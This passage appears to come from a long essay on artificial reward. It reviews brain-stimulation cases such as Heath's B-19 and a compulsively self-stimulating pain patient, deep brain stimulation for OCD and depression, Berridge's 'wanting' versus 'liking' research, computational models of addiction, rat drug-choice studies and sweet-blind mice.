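B-19 had electrodes in several parts of his brain and, for limited periods, a device with buttons for stimulating them. He soon concentrated on the septal area, which he stimulated 900 times in one three-hour session, 1,200 in another and 1,500 in a third. His rate of 300 to 500 presses an hour was far lower than that of rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, but above the 200 an hour at which Olds counted a site as rewarding. B-19 protested each time the staff took the device away. He reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)", as well as sexual arousal.

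Heath then showed B-19 a heterosexual pornographic film, and B-19 masturbated to orgasm. Later Heath paid a 21-year-old prostitute $50 to have sex with B-19 in a curtained room, while wires ran from B-19's head to recording instruments next door. Heath wrote that B-19 had an orgasm, and claimed that B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman.

Frank accepts that the work was unethical but argues that we should judge Heath by the standards of his time. She says that B-19 disliked being gay and asked to try sex with a woman. This makes the experiment look less like coercion, but it is hard to know how freely he chose, because he was suicidal and in custody, and his doctors regarded his sexuality as an illness. Some people at the time also disapproved of Heath's work. Baumeister dates the sharp public criticism of the Tulane programme to the early 1970s, just after the B-19 papers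 came out.

The scientific objections are as serious as the ethical ones. Elliot Valenstein, who had left a rat with a working lever for 20 days, criticized Heath in his 1973 book *Brain Control* for sloppy research and exaggerated results. He later accused Heath of lacking proper controls and reading what he wanted into the data. B-19 received films, encouragement and a lot of attention along with the current, and Heath had no similar patient who received everything except the current. B-19 also knew what Heath hoped to hear. Scientific American mentions a later review that casts doubt on whether he remained heterosexual. The experiment is therefore very poor evidence that stimulation can change anyone's sexual orientation. The fact that B-19 pressed for stimulation is harder to explain away, but it doesn't show what he wanted from it.

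### The pain patient

Some of the most detailed evidence of harm comes from a woman whose electrode was implanted to relieve chronic pain, not to study reward. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes this 48-year-old patient, whose electrode was in the right side of her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She could adjust the current herself and soon noticed that it produced erotic sensations. They were strongest when she left the current on at three quarters of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. The bursts increased her arousal but never brought her to orgasm.

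Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report on what followed. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. She continued despite several episodes of a racing heart. Over two years, she also developed attacks of anxiety, a sense of detachment from herself and bouts of compulsive water-drinking, and she became almost completely inactive.

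At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator. Unlike a rat, she could see what the current was doing to her life and ask other people to help her resist it, but their help didn't last because she soon demanded the stimulator back.

Her electrode was in a part of the thalamus that normally passes on touch and other sensations from the body. The current may therefore have acted as a false bodily sensation, and her reward system may have responded to it as it would to a real one. But brain scans showed that the current raised activity in both halves of her brain, so its effects extended beyond that part of the thalamus.

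Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One patient is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. Mind Hacks also describes a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the morphine-like sensation he got from switching his stimulator on and off.

### Patients who asked for more

In modern deep brain stimulation, a battery under the skin near the collarbone sends current to electrodes in the brain. Doctors use it mainly for the tremor of Parkinson's disease, but they have also tried it for severe depression and for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive thoughts and repeated rituals disrupt a person's life. For depression and OCD, surgeons deliberately place some of the electrodes in the reward system.

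Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from Frank's book, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, an area near the base of the forebrain that receives dopamine from the midbrain. When the battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man to rate his well-being and anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10.

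At 1 volt, the man rated his well-being at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts, the ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts, his well-being reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. He smiled hugely and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left him near normal on both scales and drained the expensive battery more slowly.

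The next day he asked for a higher voltage, because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that good events should be able to feel good. The man gave in and went home, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups and his doctors lost track of him.

Synofzik and two colleagues defended the refusal in a 2012 article. They argued that doctors need not go beyond a therapeutic setting because a patient wants it, just as patients don't decide how to set their pacemakers. They saw nothing inherently wrong with using stimulation to make people happier, even healthy people. They objected that nobody had shown it would benefit them, that it could cause severe harm, and that the system and the operation together cost at least $70,000.

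The comparison with a pacemaker isn't very convincing. As Frank points out, few people know how their heartbeat should be regulated, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Synofzik's remark to the patient about good events seems a better reason. If a man's well-being stays at 10 whatever happens to him, he can no longer use it to judge how his life is going.

Other doctors have had to adjust settings that raised mood too far. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2021) describes a patient who developed hypomania, an abnormally elevated and overactive mood, along with marked irritability. Both stopped when his doctors changed which contacts carried the current, but he found the new arrangement less effective for his OCD. He eventually returned to the original arrangement, this time without hypomania. Another patient with OCD was very happy with her stimulator even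 though it had not reduced her symptoms, so her doctors had to decide whether happiness alone was a reason to leave it on.

*Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* (2023) suggests that euphoria, laughter or a smile in the operating room might help doctors choose the right electrode contact and stimulation strength. However, most contacts have no noticeable effect on mood, and it isn't known whether a smile predicts that a patient will get better.

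### Relief or pleasure in the treatment of depression

The American neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano reported in 2005 that electrical stimulation had helped people with depression that no other treatment had relieved. They had treated six patients by stimulating area 25, a small region of cortex that becomes active when people think of something sad. During the operation, the first patient felt a sudden calm that vanished when the current stopped. She compared the feeling to seeing the first shoots of spring.

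Mayberg told Frank that she brings people "from minus 10 to 0" by removing something painful, and that what they do next is up to them. She said she doesn't try to make them happy. She thinks stimulating the reward system is naive, because patients will only demand more and more current.

Thomas Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist at the University of Bonn, takes the opposite view. He believes that the central symptom of depression is the inability to feel pleasure, and he stimulates his patients' medial forebrain bundle, a tract where rats showed an almost insatiable appetite for stimulation. He says these patients have never become hypomanic. The worst reaction he has seen when the current is too strong is a tingling, as if the patient had drunk too much coffee.

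If Schlaepfer is right, stimulating this tract doesn't by itself produce ecstasy in people. But his patients, unlike the rats, could not press a lever for extra pulses, so we can't infer from their calm what they would do if they could.

Whether stimulation relieves depression at all is also less certain than the first reports suggested. Several teams found that stimulating the medial forebrain bundle brought fast and lasting relief to many patients. Some quickly relapsed when the current stopped and recovered when it started again. But Pallikaras and Shizgal noted in 2022 that longer randomized trials, of this target and others, had not found a clear difference between real stimulation and a sham, with the electrodes in place but the current off. For example, Holtzheimer and colleagues reported in 2017 on 90 patients with electrodes near Mayberg's target. After six months, 20 per cent of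 those receiving current had responded, compared with 17 per cent of those receiving none.

The results for OCD have been better. In a small trial that Denys and colleagues published in 2010, symptom scores were about a quarter lower when the current in the nucleus accumbens was on than when it was off, and the patients did not know whether it was on. Few reports of euphoria come from blinded tests like this, and a patient who knows that a doctor has just raised the voltage expects to feel something.

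### Separating "wanting" from "liking"

None of this settles whether the current gave people pleasure or only an urge for more of it. The best evidence that the two can occur separately comes from rats. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the psychologist Kent Berridge recalls that in the 1980s he and most of his colleagues believed that dopamine produced pleasure. The neuroscientist Roy Wise had argued for this after finding that animals given dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for a reward, much as they do when the reward no longer comes. Wise inferred that the drugs had removed the pleasure of the reward. But an animal might also stop because it no longer wanted a reward that it would still enjoy.

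To tell these apart, Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on effort, so he used facial reactions to taste. A newborn who tastes something sweet licks its lips and moves its mouth and tongue in a relaxed rhythm. Given something bitter, it gapes, shakes its head and flails its arms. Rats share some of these reactions. An experimenter can deliver a taste straight into a rat's mouth through a small tube, so the rat reacts without first having to get the food.

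Berridge's group gave rats drugs that disrupt dopamine, expecting the rats to show less "liking" for sugar, but their facial reactions to it didn't change. The group then used a chemical to remove nearly all the dopamine from rats' brains. These rats lost all "wanting" to eat but still reacted normally to sweet tastes. In a third experiment, the group stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, which made rats intensely eager to eat without increasing their "liking" reactions.

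Studies of people later found a similar pattern. When researchers blocked dopamine or reduced its release, people said they wanted less of a food or drug but rated it just as pleasant as before. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, did not increase ratings of pleasure. Some people with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors begin to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively, apparently without enjoying these things any more than before.

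Berridge's group also looked for what does increase "liking" by injecting tiny amounts of various chemicals into different parts of rats' brains. They found a few small sites, which they call hedonic hotspots, where the right injection doubled or tripled "liking" reactions to sweetness. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and Berridge estimates about a cubic centimetre in a person. Opioids and the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals increase "liking" there, but dopamine doesn't. The same injection just outside a hotspot, even within the nucleus accumbens, may increase "wanting" while leaving "liking" unchanged or reducing it.

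The hotspots also have to work together. Stimulating one with an injection activates the others. If the experimenter suppresses another hotspot at the same time, "liking" doesn't rise, although "wanting" still may. Berridge thinks this makes intense pleasure fragile, while intense desire is easy to produce. If so, an electrode placed somewhere in the reward system would be more likely to make a person want something than enjoy it.

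These experiments are limited evidence of what patients feel when they press a button to stimulate their own brains. The electrode experiment measured whether current made food taste better, but a current could be pleasant without doing that. Pallikaras and Shizgal's work suggests that electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle reward rats mainly through fibres that don't release dopamine, so we can't infer how the current feels from evidence about dopamine alone.

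Some scientists would also reject the idea that a rat's face reveals pleasure. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that an emotion is always a conscious feeling, and that people's reports are the best evidence of it. Berridge replies that people often misjudge their own feelings, and that emotional processes can occur without conscious feeling. For example, people addicted to cocaine will, under some conditions, work for doses too small to feel. On Berridge's view, a rat could show "liking" without feeling anything. But the question about Heath's patients is whether they felt pleasure, and what they said matters more for answering it than rats' facial expressions do.

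### What the patients may have felt

Several of those words do sound more like "wanting". The man with narcolepsy was always approaching an orgasm that never came. The pain patient had the same experience for hours a day, and she sometimes begged her family to keep the current from her. In *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015) describe ordinary pleasure as a cycle in which a person is drawn to a reward, then enjoys it, then has had enough. They suggest that brain stimulation may be one of the few rewards with little or no final stage. For these two patients, the enjoyment stage may also have been incomplete.

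Other patients developed sudden desires for whatever was nearby. Berridge cites a woman who, when doctors first turned on an electrode in her subthalamic nucleus, talked so much that nobody could interrupt her. With further stimulation, she fell in love with two neurologists and tried to embrace and kiss people. A man with an electrode in his nucleus accumbens remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral, and he went there the day after his operation. A general increase in "wanting", directed at whatever attraction was nearest, would explain his visit better than pleasure from the current would.

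B-19's case is more difficult. According to Gizmodo, Berridge reviewed the records in 2004 and doubted that B-19 was enjoying himself as much as his pressing suggested. Gizmodo asks why a true pleasure button would need pressing so often. Frequent pressing is weak evidence against pleasure, because if each press gives only a short burst, a person who enjoys it has every reason to press again. Better evidence for Berridge's doubt is that B-19's reported orgasms came from masturbation and sex, not from the button alone. But B-19 did say that the current gave him pleasure, and we would need a reason to distrust him on this point in particular before setting that aside.

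People who think the current produces real pleasure can also point to patients who had no button to press. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* reports interviews with 14 people with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, one of whom said that switching on the current was like being "very much in love all of a sudden". *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience* reports that 7 of 18 people with OCD had hypomanic phases of about two days, usually after an increase in voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed these phases and wished they had lasted longer, although two found their high spirits a bit too much.

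These people had lived with terrible anxiety, and relief from it probably explains part of what they described. One of the 14 said that before the current there had been only fear. But relief doesn't explain the response of Synofzik's patient so well. At 5 volts his anxiety was nearly as bad as at 1 volt, and he still called the feeling fantastic. He was only one man, and he knew the current was on, but his answer is hard to explain if the current only took his fear away.

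Most likely, some electrodes produced pleasure, some mainly produced "wanting", and many produced a mixture that depended on the site and the strength of the current. No patient described here clearly had "wanting" without any pleasure, but the rats show that this is possible. It would be a different kind of fake from the ones a sweetener or a forger produces. Someone who drinks a calorie-free cola at least gets the sweetness, but someone who had a wire implanted to be happy, and got only a stronger urge to keep it switched on, would not even get the pleasure. The reward would be counterfeit by that person's own standard as well as by the standard of evolutionary fitness.

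It would also be hard for anyone else to notice. *Are wireheads happy?*, an essay by Yvain on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that economists usually infer what people value from what they choose. By that test, a person who gives up everything else for the button must value it most, even if they don't enjoy it. Asking the person would be a better test, but the pain patient's answer depended on when her family asked. She wanted them to take the stimulator away, and a little later she wanted it back.

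Yvain adds that a wire in a different part of the brain might produce pleasure. If Berridge is right about the hotspots, a single electrode would do this imprecisely, because it stimulates whatever is near its tip. Berridge's group increased "liking" with chemicals that act on particular receptors, including opioids, the same family of drugs as morphine and heroin.

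## Addictive drugs

Drugs are by far the most common way for people to stimulate their own reward systems. *The Prehistory of Psychoactive Drug Use* (Hagen and Tushingham, 2019) points out that most adults regularly use at least one psychoactive drug, such as caffeine, alcohol or nicotine. Unlike the current from an electrode, a drug reaches the whole brain through the blood and acts on the cells that have receptors for it.

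### How four drugs reach the dopamine system

When a rat drinks something sweet, receptors on its tongue send a signal that probably passes through two relays in the brain stem before it reaches the dopamine neurons of the midbrain (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007, *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*). Those neurons release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and a protein called the dopamine transporter soon carries it back into the cell. Normally this release depends on a stimulus in the mouth.

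Cocaine blocks the transporter that carries released dopamine back into the neuron, so dopamine stays outside the cell for longer and builds up. This amplifies the effect of dopamine release, but the neurons still have to release some dopamine first. Amphetamine can raise dopamine even when the neuron isn't firing, because it gets inside the neuron and drives stored dopamine out.

Opioids such as heroin and morphine make dopamine neurons fire more by quieting the cells that normally inhibit them. The drugs do this by activating mu-opioid receptors, many of which are on those inhibitory cells. Nicotine binds to receptors for the chemical messenger acetylcholine, including some on the dopamine neurons themselves, and excites those neurons as acetylcholine would.

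These drugs don't have to act through the eyes, ears or tongue. Schultz, who recorded the prediction errors in monkeys, says this lets them bypass a limit on dopamine release (quoted in the podcast Hear This Idea, 2020). A sense organ can respond only so strongly, which limits how much dopamine a meal can release, but that limit doesn't apply to a chemical acting directly on the brain.

Dopamine is only part of the explanation, especially for opioids, which can also increase "liking". In 1984 Pettit and colleagues destroyed dopamine fibres in rats' nucleus accumbens. The rats then took much less cocaine, but most of their heroin use recovered. The 2019 review *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* reports that surroundings affect how much rats and people value each drug, and that this effect differs so much between heroin and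 cocaine that a theory based on dopamine alone can hardly explain it.

### Pure drugs and direct routes

Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist, and Kent Berridge argued in *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective* (1997) that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are new in evolutionary terms. In their view, natural selection shaped emotions to fit circumstances. The brain normally does a lot of processing between an event and the feeling it causes, registering what has happened and whether it meets a need. A drug skips this processing and produces the feeling directly, which falsely signals that something has improved the user's fitness. Because "wanting" can outlast "liking", the user may keep taking the drug after it stops giving pleasure.

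Sex and chocolate raise dopamine, as addictive drugs do. In *Why Drugs Please Humans* (Cowles Business Media, 1998), Nesse argued that natural rewards differ because they come with "built-in dampening mechanisms", which a drug bypasses by acting directly on the brain. He accepted that people have had drugs for a long time, but said that their purity, availability and delivery had changed.

Nesse's earlier paper, *An evolutionary perspective on substance abuse*, explains why people can often safely take drugs that suppress pain, coughing or anxiety, even though these responses are useful defences. A needless cough wastes a little energy, but failing to cough when something is in the lungs can kill. Selection therefore favours defences that are triggered more often than necessary, so suppressing one often does no harm. There is no similar reason to expect drugs that produce pleasure to be safe.

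Evidence on speed supports part of the theory. Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011), in *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections*, note that drugs that reach the brain faster can be more addictive, although nobody knows why. They tested whether fast delivery makes the cues that accompany a drug more attractive. Some rats received each cocaine injection over 5 seconds and others over 90, always with a visual cue. After 24 sessions, both groups would press a lever just to see the cue, and it was about equally rewarding to each, so the test didn't explain why faster drugs can be more addictive.

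Nesse and Berridge expected addiction to persist. Mundell (1997), in *The Evolutionary Roots of Addiction*, quotes their view that it is rooted in "the fundamental design of the human nervous system". But if the purity of drugs and the way people take them make ancient brains vulnerable, the amount of addiction should still depend on which drugs people can get and in what form.

### A dopamine surge that learning cannot cancel

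Nesse and Berridge's theory doesn't say how a false signal would alter behaviour from one dose to the next. The neuroscientist A. David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), proposed a way by changing the formula for prediction error. In ordinary learning, the error δ shrinks to zero once a reward is fully expected. Redish assumed that a drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel:

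δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The term "max" means that δ takes whichever of the two values is larger, so it can never fall below D.

Suppose a dose gives an ordinary reward r of 1 and no later reward follows, so V(s′) is 0. The user has learned to expect this, so V(s) is already 1. Let D be 0.5. Then δ = max(1 + 0 − 1 + 0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, V(s) rises by a tenth of δ, from 1 to 1.05. At the next dose, the reward is less than expected and the first value in the brackets is only 0.45, but δ stays at 0.5 and V(s) rises to 1.10. V(s) keeps rising by 0.05 per dose and reaches 6 after 100 doses. With a natural reward of the same size, V(s) would have stayed at 1.

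The surge alone would not produce this runaway growth. If δ were r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, with no lower limit, the user would come to expect the surge too, and the value would settle at 1.5.

| Doses taken | Natural reward | Surge, no lower limit on δ | Surge, δ never below D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |

The important assumption in Redish's model is therefore that the brain can't offset the drug's dopamine by releasing less of its own. Redish built the model around cocaine, which only prolongs the effect of dopamine already released. The assumption is more plausible for amphetamine, which releases dopamine from neurons that aren't firing.

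In his simulations, Redish set the drug's ordinary reward, r, at 1 and the dopamine surge, D, at only 0.025. The simulated user first took the drug for its ordinary reward, and the surge came to dominate only after many doses. Drug use also became less sensitive to cost. As cost rose, consumption of the natural reward fell almost twice as steeply as consumption of the drug. In Redish's account, even an experienced user could still choose another reward over the drug if it was large enough.

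He thought it "highly unlikely" that the value of a drug really grows without limit, since the brain adapts to repeated doses. In one version of the model, the effect of dopamine shrank by 1 per cent with each dose, and the values stayed finite while the behaviour was similar. In the worked example, the value would then level off at about 6, however many doses the person took.

In this model, the lower limit on δ means that punishment can't reduce the drug's value. Suppose each dose leads to a terrible hangover, so that V(s′) is −3. With γ at 1, the first value in the brackets is 1 − 3 − 1 + 0.5 = −2.5, but δ is still 0.5, so the drug still gains value. Even someone new to the drug would learn nothing from the hangover. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, call this prediction questionable and suggest that the brain may learn about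 the unpleasant after-effects through a pathway other than dopamine.

### The blocking test

One prediction of Redish's model was that an experienced user should have two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue for the drug and one at the drug itself. Researchers have since recorded both in rats taking cocaine, although Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, notes that they occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. The evidence from people is less clear, according to *Disordered gambling*, a 2014 review.

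A more demanding prediction was that drugs would not produce blocking, in which an animal that already has one reliable cue for a reward fails to learn about a second. Suppose a tone always comes before food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone. The tone already predicts the food, so δ is zero and the rat learns little about the light. With a drug, δ should never be zero, so the light should gain value.

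Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007. As Dezfouli and colleagues describe it, one group of rats first took cocaine with a tone, and another group took it with no cue. Both groups then took cocaine with the tone and a light together. In the final test, the light was rewarding only for the rats that had first taken cocaine without the tone. For the other rats, the tone had blocked learning about the light, just as it would with food.

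In another test, described by Redish, Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. According to Redish's theory, each smaller dose should still have increased the value of the remaining lever, but the results did not fit this prediction either.

Redish suggested that most rats given cocaine are not addicted, and that the model might describe only those that are. He cites a 2014 nicotine experiment by Jaffe and colleagues. In his account, all the rats showed blocking with food and most showed it with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. The summary of the paper, *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor*, reports a simpler result. When the reward was food, the blocked cue attracted 59 per cent of lever presses and an unblocked one 69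 per cent, but when it was nicotine, there was no significant difference.

This supports Redish less strongly than a positive finding would, because an experiment can miss a real difference. His defence also makes the model harder to refute, since any rat that shows blocking can be counted as not addicted. For a fair test, experimenters would first identify the vulnerable rats by some other measure, then look for blocking.

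Dezfouli and colleagues changed the model instead. In their version, the brain keeps a running average of recent rewards as a baseline and subtracts it from δ. Regular cocaine use raises the baseline. Once the baseline reaches D, it cancels the surge, so the drug's value stops growing and a first cue can block a second. Long use also pushes the baseline above the true average, which makes ordinary rewards disappointing and the user less willing to wait for them. Redish's original formula changed only the value of the drug. Brain scans described in Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles to Evaluate Which Behaviors Will Be Rewarding* fit the newer model better on this point, because they showed a weaker error signal in people addicted to cocaine.

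Keramati and Gutkin offered another revision in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013). They divided decisions into layers, from abstract plans down to simple habits, and assumed that the drug distorts the lower layers more. Plans control early drug use, so punishment can still stop it. After long use, habits take over and punishment has much less effect. Their model allows complete blocking with a drug, but only after extensive training with the first cue, because after moderate training the habits are still changing even though the planning layers have nothing more to learn.

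All of these models treat a drug's direct effect on dopamine as the cause of addiction. *Disordered gambling* points out that Redish's version seems to imply that only drugs can cause addiction. Slot machines deliver no drug, yet some people ruin themselves playing them. Redish later agreed that a single fault could not explain every case. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) attribute addiction to several possible faults in how people make decisions. One smoker may have a habit that no longer depends on pleasure, another may care very little about the future, and a teenager may believe that smoking will make him attractive.

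### Choosing between drugs and other rewards

A rat in a cage with only a cocaine lever has little else to do, so Lenoir and colleagues gave rats an alternative to find out how much they valued cocaine. One lever delivered a dose into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day, the rats had to try each lever twice before making eight choices, so they knew what both offered. They were neither hungry nor thirsty. Overall, 94 per cent preferred saccharin.

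The researchers then tried to reverse this preference. They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, because cocaine takes about six seconds to have a visible effect. They made the rats work harder for both rewards, and they let some rats take cocaine for an hour just before choosing. The rats still preferred saccharin. So did all 11 rats that had been taking cocaine for six hours a day for about three weeks, during which their daily intake had more than tripled.

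Replacing saccharin with sugar made no difference, but when the alternative was plain water, the rats chose cocaine. A follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, required more and more lever presses for the sweet water, up to 16 times as many as for cocaine, to find the point at which each rat had no preference.

Cocaine raises dopamine in the rat's ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, far more than saccharin does, so the amount of dopamine a reward releases doesn't determine which reward an animal will choose. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that sweetness may act more strongly through the brain's own opioids, or that cocaine is less attractive because it also activates stress pathways. Redish's model allows for a rat preferring a large alternative reward, but under the model three weeks of heavy use should have made rats much less likely to choose the alternative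 over cocaine.

But when each successive dose requires more lever presses than the last, rats work harder for cocaine than for saccharin. Redish thinks that repeated pressing relies on habit while a choice between two levers relies on planning, and that the two systems assign cocaine different values. A minority of rats choose cocaine even when they have an alternative, and these tend to be the same rats that accept an electric shock to get it.

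Monkeys may also be more vulnerable than rats. Lenoir and colleagues cite experiments in which most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over dry food, even while losing a dangerous amount of weight. The food was usually unsweetened or only slightly sweet, but in one study every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet.

Rats can also prefer company to drugs. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues reported experiments in which rats chose between a drug and time with another rat. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, a 2021 review, concludes from such work that pleasant company can protect rats from taking cocaine and heroin, even after they have used drugs for a long time, while isolation and defeat by other rats generally increase drug use. In a later cocaine experiment by Venniro's group, described in *What does a dollar mean to you*, every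 rat always chose company unless the experimenters delayed it considerably or punished the rat for choosing it.

The reward of company can also be produced artificially. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) reports that certain neurons became active when rats met young rats, and that the rats would then work to have those same neurons stimulated, with no other rat involved.

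People respond to alternatives as well. Redish cites studies in which cocaine users took less cocaine when offered a choice between the drug and a larger sum of money. Some clinics use this effect by giving patients vouchers for staying off drugs, with partial success.

Many people who become addicted eventually stop without treatment. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had returned from Vietnam, where about a fifth had become addicted to heroin or other opioids. Only about one in eight of those men became addicted again, even briefly, in their first three years home, and very few were treated there. They had left behind the war, their suppliers and plenty of cheap, strong heroin. Dawson and colleagues reported in 2005 that among Americans who had once been dependent on alcohol, only a quarter had still been dependent in the past year, and only about a quarter had ever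 been treated.

How long people stay dependent on a drug doesn't match how strongly it acts on dopamine. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated in 2011 that half of Americans who become dependent on cocaine are no longer dependent after about five years, while for nicotine the same share takes about 26 years. Much of the difference is probably because cigarettes are legal and a person can smoke all day and keep a job. Surveys like this make recovery look more common than it is, because they leave out people who have died and often miss those who are in prison or homeless.

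### Plant toxins and old encounters

In *Psychotropic substance-seeking* (2002), the anthropologists Roger Sullivan and Edward Hagen argue that our ancestors' relationship with mind-altering plants goes back millions of years. They developed the argument further in 2008 with the biologist Peter Hammerstein. Apart from alcohol, all the drugs popular around the world are toxins that plants use to defend themselves, or close chemical relatives of those toxins. Tobacco makes nicotine to harm the animals that eat it, so it is puzzling that nicotine should reward a mammal at all.

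Hagen and Tushingham describe how well the human body detects these chemicals. People have about 25 genes for bitter taste receptors, and all the common plant drugs taste bitter. Swallowed toxins can also trigger vomiting. The gut and liver break many of them down, and the blood-brain barrier keeps most of the rest out of the brain. Natural selection is unlikely to have produced and kept these defences if our ancestors had rarely encountered such poisons.

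Perhaps people seek small doses of plant toxins because the toxins once helped protect them from parasites. Many plant poisons attack the nervous systems of worms, ticks and fleas, and most of the popular plant drugs are toxic to parasitic worms. In some hunter-gatherer groups, people who use more tobacco or cannabis have fewer worm infections. Hagen and Tushingham compare the appetite for such plants to the appetite for salt, which people have without knowing what sodium does. The body also breaks down toxins more slowly during an infection, which could be a way of keeping a medicine in the blood longer.

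Such an appetite would have to be precise, because the useful dose is close to a harmful one. A smoker absorbs about 1 milligram of nicotine from a cigarette, and a person chewing tobacco absorbs about 4 per wad. A dose of 4 to 8 milligrams can cause burning in the mouth, vomiting and diarrhoea. Smokers keep the level in their blood fairly constant by smoking differently when the nicotine content of their cigarettes changes. Rats do something similar with cocaine. This regulation is hard to reconcile with a value that grows at every dose.

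Hagen and Tushingham also point to children, who rarely use drugs before the age of ten. Adults keep cigarettes away from them, but not caffeine, which is in many soft drinks and chocolates sold to children. Even so, children consume much less of it than adults, and their intake rises in adolescence along with other drug use. An evolved caution about toxins during growth would explain this, but so would children drinking little coffee.

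The evidence for a medicinal appetite is still weak. The link between smoking and worms could have other causes. For example, people with heavy infections may feel too ill to smoke. The reward doesn't need a special evolutionary explanation either. Mice pressed levers for laser light in their brains, although none of their ancestors had encountered a laser. Nicotine kills insects by acting on acetylcholine receptors, and mammals have related receptors on their dopamine neurons. A chemical that evolved to poison insects could therefore reward a much larger animal by accident, at a dose too small to poison it.

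Sullivan and his colleagues show that many of the chemicals are old, but this conflicts less than it seems to with Nesse and Berridge's argument, which depends on purity and delivery. *Classical and novel psychoactive substances* (2013) reviews both accounts and describes the mismatch theory, in which distillation and purification developed faster than our defences could evolve. Many of those defences also depend on swallowing. A person who chews a coca leaf tastes something bitter and absorbs the cocaine slowly, whereas injected cocaine bypasses the tongue and gut and reaches the brain before the liver can break much of it down.

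Nesse and Berridge therefore have the better explanation of injected heroin and smoked cocaine, while the plant toxin account is most plausible for tobacco and other plants that people use in nearly natural form. If that account is right about tobacco, part of the reward from nicotine may have evolved because it got people to take medicine against worms. The same dose would then produce a true signal in a forager with worms and a false one in a smoker without them.

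## Sweet taste without calories

A calorie-free sweetener is a much milder false reward than an injected drug. The drug bypasses the tongue and the gut, but people swallow a sweetener like food, so the body has more than one chance to detect that the calories are missing.

Sweetness is a useful proxy for energy because an animal must decide within seconds whether to swallow something, long before the energy in it reaches the blood. Jin and Zuker (2021) describe mammals' attraction to sweet tastes as innate, like their rejection of bitter ones.

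The sweet signal starts at a receptor on the tongue made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Sugars, artificial sweeteners and some proteins can each activate this receptor by attaching to different parts of it, according to the review *Natural Sweetness and Bioactivity*. Sucralose, for example, is table sugar with chlorine atoms in place of some of its hydroxyl groups (pairs of oxygen and hydrogen atoms). It still tastes sweet, but the body gets no calories from it.

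### Mice that cannot taste sweetness

If sugar were rewarding only for its taste, an animal that couldn't taste sweetness would have no reason to choose sugar water over plain water. De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, using mice without TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to pass on sweet signals.

Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious* describes the experiment. At first these sweet-blind mice showed no preference for sugar water, while normal mice strongly preferred it. The researchers then gave both kinds water and sugar water on alternate days for six days, and by the end the sweet-blind mice preferred the sugar water too. When the researchers used sucralose instead, normal mice drank more of it than water, but sweet-blind mice did not. The sweet-blind mice must have been responding to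 an effect sugar had after they swallowed it.

The same group later described a version of the method in more detail in *The Insular Cortex Controls Food Preferences Independently of Taste Receptor Signaling* (Oliveira-Maia, de Araujo and colleagues, 2012). The mice had no food or water for 20 to 22 hours before each session. The researchers always put the sugar on the side of the cage where each mouse had preferred not to drink. Each mouse had half an hour to drink on each of six training days, with only sugar water on three days and only plain water on the other three. The sugar water was about two and a half times as sugary as cola. When the mice could then choose between the two sides for ten minutes, five of the seven with recording electrodes drank more from the sugar side.

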